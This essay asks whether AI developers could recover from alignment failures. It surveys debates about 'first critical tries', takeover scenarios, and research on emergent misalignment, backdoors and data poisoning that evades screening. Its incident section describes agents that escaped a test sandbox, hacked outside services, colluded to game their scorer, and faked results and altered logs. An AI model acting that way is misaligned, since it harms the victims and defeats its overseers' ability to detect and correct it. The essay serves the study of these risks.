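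Developers may survive thousands of small failures with AI and still have only one chance at the project as a whole. Yudkowsky imagines a French official who misses this distinction, arguing that war isn't a one-shot problem since soldiers get many tries at killing other soldiers. He compares this to the founders of a shoe company, who can redesign a bad shoe as often as they like but usually get only one try at the company.

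The case helps him less in other respects. A commenter on the essay points out that the German plan was a one-shot plan too, and it worked. France also recovered. Its allies were still free, and four years later they helped drive the Germans out. Its defeat was recoverable because others who shared its goals could still reverse it. To make a failure unrecoverable, a superintelligence would have to defeat everyone's allies as well.

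Another commenter wondered whether "one-shot" means anything more than "fatal". Nobody can undo an extinction, so every threat of extinction might seem to qualify. A useful reply in the same discussion calls a try critical when the attempt itself is likely to prevent further attempts. If a mission to deflect an asteroid fails, there may still be time to launch another, and the asteroid will not interfere with the launch. A failed attempt to align a superintelligence might produce one that blocks further attempts.

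### Who would be able to take over?

An AI would need a great deal of power to stop everybody on Earth from trying again. Carlsmith uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for the position of an AI, or a group of AIs, that would succeed if it tried to disempower humanity. He admits that there may be no exact moment when this begins, because each new system might simply have a better chance than the last. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of advantage:

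| Kind | Who could disempower humanity | Could people avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI, without help from any other | Yes, if the rest of the world stays strong enough |
| Coordination | Several AIs that are able to act together | Harder than the unilateral kind |
| Short-term correlation | Several AIs that each grab power within a short period, without a common plan | Harder still |
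| Long-term correlation | Several AIs that each grab power over a long period, without a common plan | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have time to respond |

Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent any single AI from ever having a unilateral advantage. They could spread power widely, including the power that comes from AI, and keep improving their defences. This would be difficult if one system started far ahead, or could copy and improve itself faster than anyone could respond.

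The obvious guard against a powerful AI is another powerful AI. A company may need a superintelligent security system to keep out a superintelligent hacker, and a superintelligent supervisor to check an assistant whose work nobody understands. But these AIs might then be able to take over together with the ones they are meant to guard against. Carlsmith suggests relying more on people and on tools that have no goals of their own, and cutting off the channels through which AIs could conspire. He thinks this could be an important defence against AIs that are only somewhat smarter than people, but expects it to be difficult with much smarter ones.

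AIs with a correlation advantage would not need to conspire. Suppose one AI escapes from a laboratory and starts copying itself onto computers in one country, and another that has never heard of the first later does the same elsewhere. People may be able to deal with the first before facing the second if the escapes are six months apart, but perhaps not if they are days apart. A war or natural disaster could give many AIs the same opportunity at once. One AI's open revolt might also draw in others that hoped to share in what it gained.

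Yudkowsky dismisses the hope that several superintelligences would keep one another in check. He expects them to strike a bargain that suits all of them, and sees no reason why it should include sparing the Earth. He also says that this plan could be tried only once, because everyone would be dead if it failed.

Carlsmith would partly agree, since he counts the moment when a group of AIs first has a coordination advantage as another type of first critical try. But more has to go wrong for people to fail it. A coordination advantage leads to disaster only if every AI that the plot needs joins in and they manage to work together, whereas a unilateral advantage leads to disaster if one AI decides to use it. So even if people cannot prevent premise 1 from coming true, they may be able to steer toward a less dangerous version of it.

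### Getting it right first time

Carlsmith also denies that having a single try is frightening in itself, because what matters is how likely failure is. Anyone who drinks from a new bottle of water has one try at avoiding poison, and if the water kills them, they can't learn from the mistake. People don't worry about this because bottled water is hardly ever poisonous.

People sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as in Carlsmith's example of the moon landing. They do it by practising in similar conditions with less at stake. Two months before the landing, two of Apollo 10's crew flew a lander to within about nine miles of the moon's surface and came back up. Carlsmith says the real worry about AI is whether people can practise in this way, and that this is separate from whether they get only one try.

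Yudkowsky replies that engineers who succeed on the first try have chosen problems they already mostly understand. If someone asked an aerospace engineer to use NASA's methods to make a contagious virus that safely stops ageing, the engineer would refuse. Those methods start with a design that should work for well-known reasons, and nobody has such a design for the virus. Yudkowsky thinks people understand ageing much better than they understand what happens inside a language model.

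Yudkowsky also thinks that practising on safe AI is a poor way to find out whether a dangerous one can be trusted. He compares it to lending a man ten dollars to find out whether to trust him with a billion, when the man can work out which sum is worth stealing. Daniel Kokotajlo, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, makes a similar point in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. A dummy of the right weight can replace an astronaut in a rocket test because the rocket behaves the same with either, but an AI may notice that it is being tested and behave well only until the test ends.

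This is a good reason to distrust a clean record, but it does not justify giving up on tests. Bank managers find people they can trust with large sums by looking at more than how those people handle small change. They can also call in auditors, so they do not have to rely on trust alone.

### Learning something or learning enough

Some of Yudkowsky's critics accept much of the one-shot argument. Paul Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. He also thinks that AIs might disempower humanity abruptly and permanently, possibly without clear warning. But he criticizes Yudkowsky for often treating the need to succeed on the first critical try as if it meant that people cannot learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures.

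Researchers already have small models of alignment failures, and Christiano thinks they can learn a lot in advance, including how an AI might pretend to be aligned. He also doubts that developers will ever have to apply their methods to a far more intelligent AI in a single jump, because they can keep training AI as it gradually becomes more intelligent. And he expects AI to speed up alignment research considerably before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. These are all responses to premise 3, that a change in conditions may break the methods, because they are reasons to expect a smaller change.

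Yudkowsky insists that he never said people could learn nothing. NASA learned from earlier probes and France learned from the First World War, but they did not learn enough, and France also learned some false lessons that made matters worse. He does not think gradual progress helps much. Mars Observer travelled to Mars continuously and the German battalions came out of the forest one after another, but NASA still lost the probe and France was still defeated.

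A commenter on the essay adds a comparison with the atomic bomb. If you fear that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, it does not help to set off one a tenth as powerful and then work your way up. Small steps are useful only if the early ones make the later ones safer.

Christiano argues that developers can correct an AI as they continue to train it, whereas nobody can correct a bomb while it is exploding. But an AI's opportunities may change suddenly even if its abilities grow slowly. A bank clerk who is given the key to the vault becomes no cleverer, but he can now steal what is inside, and his manager may not learn much about whether he will from his years of honesty without the key.

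Christiano is more worried about institutions than about the science. Developers usually fix a fault because their product will not work until they do. He expects that developers will be able to build valuable AI without solving alignment, so they may have no commercial need to solve it until it is too late.

### Each generation aligns the next

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, proposes breaking the leap to superintelligence into small steps. Developers would begin with an AI that reliably follows instructions on research projects that take a human expert a year. They would ask it to build a successor that is just as reliable on two-year projects, then ask that successor to build another, and so on. No AI in the chain would have to align anything much more capable than itself.

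The early AIs also would not have to be fit to rule the world, and most people would not be fit to rule it either. The essay mentions a seemingly kind college friend who said that, given the chance, he would kill everyone and replace them with a soup of computing matter designed to feel as much pleasure as possible.

The 2025 essay suggests two ways that AIs able to manage only year-long projects might evaluate a successor that takes on two-year ones. Several of them could assess its work together, or they could test it on questions they already have the answers to, such as forecasts of events that have since happened. The second method sounds sensible for forecasting, but it is harder to think of a question with a known answer that would test whether an AI would remain loyal if it had the power to do otherwise.

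In a passage the essay quotes from their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI would have to be cleverer than human geniuses to solve the alignment problem, and that nobody should build or trust such an AI before the problem is solved. They add that an honest human-level AI would say it could not do the job. The essay replies that geniuses may be unnecessary, since developers could run thousands of AI researchers at once, each capable of year-long projects. It also asks why an AI that learned to follow instructions on such projects would stop following them on similar ones.

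One possible answer is that the AI never learned to obey and was only pretending. The essay leaves open whether this would happen. A commenter objected that the plan's first step already assumes a solution to alignment, and pointed out that AI at the time still cheated on hour-long programming tasks. Developers can often catch such cheating by running the program, but it is much harder to tell whether alignment research would make the next AI more obedient or merely better at escaping supervision.

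The early AIs might also be able to seize power by building successors secretly loyal to them. The essay concedes this, but says they would have to disobey instructions on a research task very like the ones in their training. That would be a smaller change of conditions than being put in charge of an army. They would still be in the bank clerk's situation, because the work would be familiar and only the opportunity would be new.

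Like Christiano, the essay disputes premise 3, by replacing one large change with many small ones. This moves the critical try earlier, when AI is weaker and people can check more of what it does. That would be a real improvement, but if nobody noticed a fault in an early AI, all the later ones might inherit it, as Augustine thought Adam's descendants had inherited his. Each new generation would also be another chance for a fault to appear.

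### How much would carry over?

One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay concluded that the disagreement must be quantitative. Both sides accept that people can learn something about alignment from weaker AI, but they disagree about how much of that knowledge will still hold once AI is able to take over.

Sam Marks, an AI researcher whose earlier criticism of Yudkowsky came up in the same discussion, thinks there is some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe at each level of AI ability, but he expects preparation with weaker AI to change that chance substantially. He thinks Yudkowsky points out ways this preparation can fail but seldom engages with the best reasons to expect it to succeed. This criticism seems fair when applied to the argument from the three disasters. They show that good preparation is sometimes not enough, but they don't show how often it fails, especially with AI.

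A former aerospace engineer in the same discussion gives some failure rates. Up to about 2009, roughly half of all cubesats (very small satellites, often student projects) never made contact after launch or fell silent within days. Later, around a fifth did. The engineer credits most of the improvement to serious companies launching many copies of one design, and to beginners buying parts that had already flown. So the later satellites did better partly because they were not really first tries.

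Kokotajlo likewise treats being a first try as a matter of degree. The eleventh flight of an identical space capsule is hardly a first try, even if the astronauts are new. He suggests that people could make the first critical try with AI less of a first by rehearsing it in very realistic tests, provided the AI could not tell the difference. They could also make it less critical by adding layers of monitoring and backup, so that they would survive a failure. This would undermine premise 4, because somebody could still correct the error. He doubts that companies racing one another will do enough of either, and puts the chance of failure at roughly 80 or 90 per cent if they carry on as they are.

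More time would make both easier. A commenter on *The Problem*, an essay that presents MIRI's case, thinks an AI takeover would be about a third as likely if people had three years to work with nearly human-level AI before it became obviously superintelligent.

These are personal estimates, and nobody can check them by running a dangerous superintelligence, but developers can check whether a repair to one AI model still works in the next. If repairs often fail between two fairly similar models, it would be rash to expect them to survive a much larger change. If they usually last, that is encouraging, although the evidence will come only from models that their makers could survive.

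## How well have AI failures so far been repaired?

After an AI system misbehaves, its makers have to repair both the system and whatever it damaged. Researchers have mostly studied how to repair the system in the laboratory, by deliberately making a model misaligned and then trying to undo it. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had to make both kinds of repair outside the laboratory, after their AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) broke into other people's systems.

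### A bad habit that spread

Developers train a language model to predict a vast amount of text, and then train it on examples of how an assistant should behave. They or their customers can add a much smaller round of training, called fine-tuning, to prepare it for a particular job. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each with an answer that contained a security hole and no warning about it. The model learned to write insecure code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it also began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice when people asked about things unrelated to code. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment.

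Flawed code alone did not seem to be enough. When users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a good reason, such as a security lesson, a model trained on the same answers appeared to stay well behaved. Betley's team guessed that the motive made the difference, since an assistant that hands over faulty code unasked presumably means harm.

OpenAI researchers looked for the cause inside the model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) begins by showing that training a model on bad advice about health, law, money or car maintenance has the same effect as training it on bad code. A model trained on wrong answers about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than ridiculous advice.

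They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the thousand that had become most active after the bad training and turned each one up to see its effect. The feature with the strongest effect, which they named the "toxic persona", is normally most active when the model reads the words of morally dubious characters. Turning it up made an aligned GPT-4o answer like a comic villain, and turning it down in the misaligned models suppressed much of their misbehaviour. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, later did much the same with four models that anyone can download. They brought misaligned models almost back to normal by adjusting single features.

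The likely explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters from its training text, some of them wicked. Training it to give bad advice strengthens a character who would give such advice, and that character also behaves badly in other ways.

This also suggests why the damage was so easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o that they had made misaligned with 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on correct code. After 35 steps, which used about 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers to their test questions were misaligned, and this was a single ambiguous answer. Training on good health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5%, although health has nothing to do with code. Augustine thought of a vice as a wound in something otherwise healthy, which fits this experiment rather well.

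The recovery was less complete on a wider set of tests. Every kind of misbehaviour became rarer, but some kinds had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one retrained on correct code, so the health advice may have suppressed the bad character without removing the original bad habit. Wang and colleagues say their result covers only this type of misalignment.

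If the repair had failed, the researchers could have discarded the model, because they still had the original GPT-4o. Anyone who keeps a copy of a model from before it went wrong can use that copy instead of repairing the model, provided they discover the failure.

### Repairs that hid the fault

The 2024 experiment "Sleeper Agents" had already shown that detecting a model's failures can be difficult. Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave well until a particular cue, the trigger, appeared in a prompt, and then to misbehave. (Betley's team adapted their insecure code from this work.) Engineers call such a hidden behaviour a backdoor. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, the backdoors survived standard safety methods, including training on good examples, training on people's ratings of answers, and adversarial training, which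 exposes a model to prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour and teaches it to respond well. Adversarial training sometimes made matters worse because the models learned to recognise their triggers more exactly, so they looked safer in tests than they were.

Hubinger's team planted those backdoors deliberately, but Dubiński and colleagues found that ordinary attempts at repair can leave something like a backdoor behind. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations, far more than the 120 examples that had seemed to cure it before. The model then passed the usual tests, but it gave a few misaligned answers when asked to write its replies to the same questions as computer code.

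They tried several other remedies, and each time they compared ordinary questions with questions that contained some reminder of the bad training:

| Training | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers with a reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4o: one part insecure code mixed with four parts good conversations | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
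| GPT-4o: one part poisonous fish recipes mixed with four parts harmless recipes without fish | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| GPT-4.1: insecure code that the user had asked for as teaching material | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The clearest example of what went wrong is a model trained on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. It gave harmless replies to someone who was bored on a road trip, but gave a misaligned reply nearly one time in eleven to someone who was bored on a fishing trip.

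The figure of 0.41% is small, so the 10,000 conversations mostly worked. Mixing good examples in with the bad ones from the start helped much less. This result is more worrying because bad examples that slip into a developer's training data will normally be mixed with good ones.

Another remedy, inoculation prompting, tells the model during training that the user wants the bad behaviour, so that it will not behave that way when nobody asks. Anthropic has used it on its own commercial models. Dubiński and colleagues tested it by training models on 90 questions whose answers all fitted the life of Adolf Hitler (his favourite composer is Wagner, for example). Without inoculation, the models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question came in the same format as the training data. With inoculation, most of them almost never did. But when the researchers used the inoculation prompt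 again after training, which told the model to adopt an unexpected character, nearly every answer was Hitler. Some of the models also claimed to be Hitler when the prompt told them never to adopt an unexpected character.

Dubiński and colleagues still think these remedies are worth using because they reduce misbehaviour. But when a repaired model passes its tests, that is evidence only about the situations tested. Even a bad result can be hard to interpret. The benchmark paper *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) includes examples of models that give misaligned answers equally often but misbehave in different ways, so a repair might reduce the total number of misaligned answers without reducing the worst kind.

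Unlike Augustine's redeemed, who can no longer sin, a retrained model can still misbehave, and its makers may not know what would trigger it. Looking inside the model may help. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature was already more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the model still passed every test of its behaviour. They propose using such features as an early warning, but acknowledge that it helped to know already what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

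### Poison that passes inspection

Two papers from late 2026 show how hard it could be for a developer to avoid all this by finding and removing the bad examples before training.

In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic had the company's model Claude try to get harmful data past a screening system much like the ones Anthropic uses on its own training data. The data had to pass the screen and still make a small research model misaligned. Claude could practise against the screen without limit, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

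The researchers made the game one-sided on purpose. A real attacker would not normally get to practise against the company's own screen, and the screen is only one of several defences. The researchers can also use what Claude wrote to build a better screen. Still, the result means a developer cannot treat data as harmless just because it passed a screen.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding good data can make bad data more harmful. They told a model to answer everything in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but earlier research had shown that a model can pass its traits to a copy of itself through data that seems unrelated to them. When they trained a fresh copy on these lists alone, it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that a normal copy had written for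 other users, it answered Michael in German 72% of the time but never answered anyone else in German.

The reason seems to be that the 5,000 lists always combined the number task with the name Michael, so training could not separate their effects and attached the German mainly to the task. The extra lists had the same task without the German, which left Michael as the only explanation. Clarke and colleagues put this into a formula for *L*, the share of the trait that the copy shows when it meets the trigger:

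*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*p* + *c*/(*a* + *qn*))

Here *p* is the number of poisoned examples, *n* is the number of clean ones, and *q* measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* measure how strongly training keeps the model to its old behaviour on the task and on the trigger. With the illustrative values *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500 and 5,000 poisoned examples, *L* is about 3% without clean data and about 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. These figures are close to what happened, but the constants were chosen to fit.

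Speaking German to Michael is harmless, but the same thing happened with misalignment. Clarke and colleagues trained a small model on examples of cheating at simple tasks, together with an inoculation prompt. When they reused that prompt after training, 6.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before any training. When clean examples made up four-fifths of the data, the figure rose to 15.7% with the inoculation prompt but stayed at 4.5% with an ordinary one. Testing the cheating examples without the clean ones would therefore have revealed almost no problem.

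Most of these experiments used two small models, and nobody knows yet whether the effect appears in the much longer training of a large one. But there is some evidence from a large model that removing bad data is a poor repair. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied faults in a version of Google's Gemini, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail people in a very contrived test. Gemini had learned these faults from example answers written by another model. Dropping some small sets of questions from training left the faults in place, but training on a different model's answers to the same questions removed the faults. As in Wang's experiment, good examples helped more than just removing bad ones.

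### The break-in at Hugging Face

Outside the laboratory, developers have to discover a failure before they can start repairing it, and by then there may be victims.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased model could attack computer systems. It ran the tests in an environment that was supposed to have no internet connection, and it switched off some of the usual safeguards to see the model's full abilities. In July, the agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website people use to share AI models.

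The trouble had begun in May, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk by OpenAI. Agents stuck on a task started leaving notes for one another on an internal server, and other agents replied. By 4 July there was so much of this activity that the server failed. OpenAI cancelled the logins the agents had obtained, deleted their messages and fixed the flaw they had used to take control of the server.

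This repair lasted four days. On 8 July an agent concluded that it could not solve its task honestly, and set up a new message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes what followed. Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group that investigated the incident with METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. More than fifty agents posted on the board within a few hours. Over the following days about 1,200 agents used it to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how their test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

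OpenAI repaired the server on 4 July, which removed a way to cheat but left the agents as ready to cheat as before.

OpenAI noticed the strange behaviour and investigated, but did not at first know that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. It found out when it asked for the stolen logins to be cancelled and learned that they already had been, because of the attack. Abdullahi (2026), in *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*, reports that the agents had also got into four other public services. They had broken into OpenAI's own research systems too, and Greenblatt says this continued after 13 July, where the investigation stopped.

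People could cancel logins and close the holes, but they could not undo the fact that agents had seen data that was not theirs. Both companies are still in business. Investigators could reconstruct events in some detail because the records survived, despite the agents' attempts to falsify evidence. In more than 7% of the transcripts examined, agents had faked the results of their own commands, although these were crude trials and easy to spot. Agents also altered some logs, even though they knew the transcripts did not come from those logs. Greenblatt adds that the agents seldom seemed to want to deceive people and were mostly trying to fool the scorer.

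OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that the safeguards on its public products would have identified the agents' actions as unsafe. That may be right, but the outside investigators did not examine the company's safeguards or its plans for repair, so OpenAI is the only source for the claim.

### Failures that nobody noticed

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models got into outside systems without permission. Anthropic found these incidents by looking through old records. In each case, Claude was taking a security test and had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it was connected to the real internet because the partner that built the tests had made a mistake.

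Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and announced them on 30 July. In August, while gathering material for METR, the company came across transcripts the search had missed and found a fourth break-in, from January. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and had Claude read the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. This search found the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

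The wider search is reassuring, and few industries could check their past so thoroughly. It would be more reassuring if the reader had not been another Claude, which might share a blind spot with the models it was checking. But for about seven months nobody at Anthropic knew there was anything to repair, so Anthropic's skill at repair cannot be the reason no disaster followed.

### Skill or weakness?

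A parent can end a toddler's tantrum in a supermarket by carrying him out, but this works well only because he is small. Similarly, to judge whether people are good at repairing AI, it helps to ask whether their repairs would still have worked on a system able to resist them.

The best evidence of real skill comes from an experiment in which AI did the repairing. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude devised new training to correct ten known faults, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to talk a model out of its rules. The best methods greatly reduced the faults on tests that the agents had not used during development. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the one the agents had practised on, so a repair can still work after at least a modest change of model.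 Twenty-eight experienced human researchers, with up to eight hours each, did worse.

Chen and colleagues chose faults that researchers already knew how to measure. With a hidden trigger, there is no score to improve until somebody finds it. Their models also did not resist treatment, and neither did GPT-4o when Wang's team retrained it. As far as anyone reports, the "Sleeper Agents" models did not resist either, but standard training still failed to fix them.

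The agents at OpenAI put up some resistance by faking results and altering logs. They failed partly because they could not reach the records that mattered. Keeping records where agents cannot alter them is a sensible precaution, and whoever arranged it deserves some credit. But these agents had already got through several other barriers, and a more capable group might have got through this one.

METR reached a similar verdict on Anthropic. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such damage, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment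 training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The review was fairly quick and based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but removed nothing from it.

Anthropic is also less confident about faults that are harder to see. In its *Risk Report* (2026), it calls it "likely" that it could prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that it knows about, or from misalignment that appears only in certain situations. For misalignment that is both unknown and present everywhere in a model's behaviour, it says only "somewhat likely", though it thinks a severe case of this is very unlikely to exist. One limitation the report lists is that models' abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as the models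 grow.

Recoveries so far have been partly due to skill, but only where someone had noticed the fault and could measure it. Where no one had, they were mostly due to the weakness of the systems, which will not last. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. More capable models should be better at making repairs, as Chen's experiment suggests, but they will also be harder to repair if they resist it.

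## What must a creator have in order to recover from a failure?

Suppose a farmer's bull escapes from its field. To get it back, the farmer or a friendly neighbour has to be uninjured, and somebody has to notice that the bull is gone. They need enough strength or help to move the bull against its will, and they need to know how to do it. They also need a gate that the bull didn't break when it escaped.

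A maker whose creature goes wrong needs much the same things:

1. The maker survives, or an ally does who wants the same ends.
2. One of them notices the failure in time to act.
3. They have more power than the creature.
4. They know a remedy.
5. They have a means of applying it that the failure has not broken.

A failure can become unrecoverable when just one of these is missing. Anthropic lacked the second when its model's January break-in went unnoticed, "Sleeper Agents" lacked the fourth, and Viking 1's engineers lacked the fifth.

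A creator needs to be more powerful than its creature only if the creature resists. A doctor can treat a weightlifter who is stronger than she is, as long as he holds still. On many Christian accounts, God also needs the creature's cooperation, because although he has more than enough power, he wants sinners to repent freely. Developers have an easier task in this respect, because they can retrain a model without first getting it to repent.

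A maker needs all five things, so fairly good odds on each can still mean poor odds overall. If each has a 90 per cent chance of being in place, and the chances are independent, all five are in place only 59 per cent of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). A clever opponent makes this worse, because it needs to remove only one of them and can plan ahead to target the easiest.

### The arithmetic of trying again

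Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds. Let *s* be the chance that, if it fails, the maker still has everything needed to put things right and try again. The maker's chance of succeeding in the end, *P*, is then the chance of succeeding at once plus the chance of failing, recovering and being back at the start:

*P* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*sP*

Solving for *P* gives:

*P* = *p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)*s*)

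The second column of this table shows the results when each attempt has a 20 per cent chance of success. In the third column, the maker learns enough from the first failure he survives to raise that chance to 60 per cent for every later attempt.

| Chance of surviving a failure (*s*) | Eventual success, no learning | Eventual success, with learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
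| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

A creator who survives half of their failures is no better off than one who has a single try with a one-in-three chance of success. Most of the benefit of surviving failures comes when survival is nearly certain.

A maker who reaches a second attempt has a 0.6 / (1 − 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.75 chance of eventually succeeding. He has a 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 chance of reaching it, so his total chance of success, shown in the third column, is 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.50.

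Learning makes no difference to the top row, because nobody is left to use the lesson. It makes no difference to the bottom row either, because a maker who always survives succeeds in the end whether he learns or not. But learning reduces his average number of failures before success from four to about 1.3. *P* leaves out this difference, which would matter to anyone who had to live through the failed attempts.

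The formula assumes that the odds stay the same from one attempt to the next, apart from the one improvement in the third column. It also assumes that the maker has unlimited time, never gives up, and can tell failure from success. Finally, it assumes that success is possible, because if *p* is zero, even a maker who lives for ever will never succeed.

The formula also assumes that one success is enough, which may not be true for AI. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* points out that people who get the first critical try right may go on to build an even more powerful AI, which they will also have to get right. If people had to succeed with ten generations of AI, with a 90 per cent chance each time and no way to recover from a failure, their chance of succeeding every time would be about 35 per cent.

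In these terms, the one-shot argument is that *s* is close to zero once an AI could take over, so people must rely almost entirely on *p*. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree mostly about how far work on weaker AI can raise *p* beforehand. Kokotajlo's extra monitoring and backup would mainly raise *s*. Nobody knows the value of either number, and the 0.2 in the table is only an illustration.

### The chess master

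William James, the American philosopher and psychologist, described a creator who is certain to recover. In "The Dilemma of Determinism", a talk to Harvard divinity students that he published in 1884, he argued that some things in the world are left to chance. To address the possible worry that God could not then be in charge of the world, James compared God to an expert playing chess against a novice. The expert cannot foresee what the novice will do, but he is sure to win because he knows every move the novice could make and how to answer it.

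James's creator leaves parts of his plan blank in the same way. He settles how the world will end up, waits to see which possibilities people choose, and then decides what to do next. James accepted that this means God sometimes intervenes by miracle, though perhaps so slowly and quietly that nobody can tell.

The expert's certainty comes partly from the rules. However badly the novice wants to win, he has to move one piece at a time and then wait. He cannot hide the board or lock the expert out of the room. The expert can use his next move to repair a mistake, and the rules guarantee him a next move until the game is over. Developers also set rules for their AI, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face broke them. With a superintelligence, people would also be in the novice's position.

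Another difficulty with the chess game as a picture of providence is that the expert wants to beat the novice, whereas God is supposed to love people. In *Providence as “Responsible Risk-Taking”*, Johannes Grössl (2025) discusses several such comparisons, including one with a master rug-maker who works his children's mistakes into the pattern. He objects that none of them explains how God could guarantee a particular result. For example, God might want people not to destroy themselves, or at least a certain number of them to love him freely. Grössl thinks God couldn't force people to love him the way an expert can force checkmate, because forcing love is logically impossible.

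The expert may also lose pieces on the way to winning, and James did not think a good ending would make such losses good. In the same talk he discussed a murder in Brockton, Massachusetts, and would not stop calling it evil just because it belonged to some larger whole. James's God can win whether or not anyone commits the murder, so he doesn't need it. This puts James much closer to Echavarría than to Plantinga, whose God needs somebody to sin.

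### A game the maker can lose

James's expert never loses. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Norbert Wiener asked whether a creator could play a real game, one the creator might lose, against its own creature. Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things.

Wiener found a game between a creator and his creature in the Book of Job and in *Paradise Lost*, where the Devil, whom God made, plays against God for human souls. The Devil is supposed to be very clever, yet only a fool would play against someone who knows everything and can do anything. Wiener concluded that if the contest is real, God must be less than all-powerful and may well lose. He regarded "omnipotence" as a reverent but loose word for very great power. Augustine would have denied that the contest was real, because he assumed that God can prevent whatever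 he does not wish to permit.

Wiener then turned to makers whose power is certainly limited. Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a program that learned to play checkers (draughts). A program of this kind scores each legal move on factors such as how many pieces it has and how freely they can move. After a series of games, it adjusts the weight of each factor according to which ones were associated with winning. After about a day of this, Samuel's program could beat him fairly regularly. Samuel was not an expert player, and he began to win again after some instruction and practice.

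A creator can lose to his creation and recover. Arthur Samuel recovered easily from losing to his checkers program because he lost only some games and could see at once that he had lost them. He could also have switched the computer off whenever he liked, however well it played. A superintelligence that aimed to stay on would try to prevent that. Practice helps a creator recover only while he can still catch up, and no amount of it would now enable anyone to beat the best chess programs.

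Wiener also retold three stories about people who lose control of magic. In the *Thousand and One Nights*, a fisherman lets a jinni out of a jar and learns that it means to kill him. He asks it to show him how anyone so large could have fitted inside, and when it climbs back in he shuts the lid. In a poem by Goethe, a sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and forgets the spell to stop it. The sorcerer comes home and saves him from drowning. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a couple wish for £200 and receive it because their son has died at work. They wish him back, and when a ghost knocks at the door they use their last wish to send it away.

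An ally with more power than the broom saves the apprentice. The fisherman is far weaker than the jinni and survives by outwitting it, which is little help to people whose opponent is cleverer than they are. The couple notice the failure at once and have two wishes left, but their only means of repair is the same paw that went wrong.

Wiener thought that people usually get what they want by checking their progress and turning back when something is wrong. He feared machines whose work nobody could inspect until it was finished. He said he would hate to ride in the first self-steering car unless it had a handle he could grab if it headed for a tree. The handle helps only if the passenger sees the tree, and Wiener made a similar point about fail-safe devices. Engineers can design a pump to empty itself instead of bursting when it breaks down, because they know that pumps burst. He thought such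 devices were of very little use against a danger that nobody had recognised.

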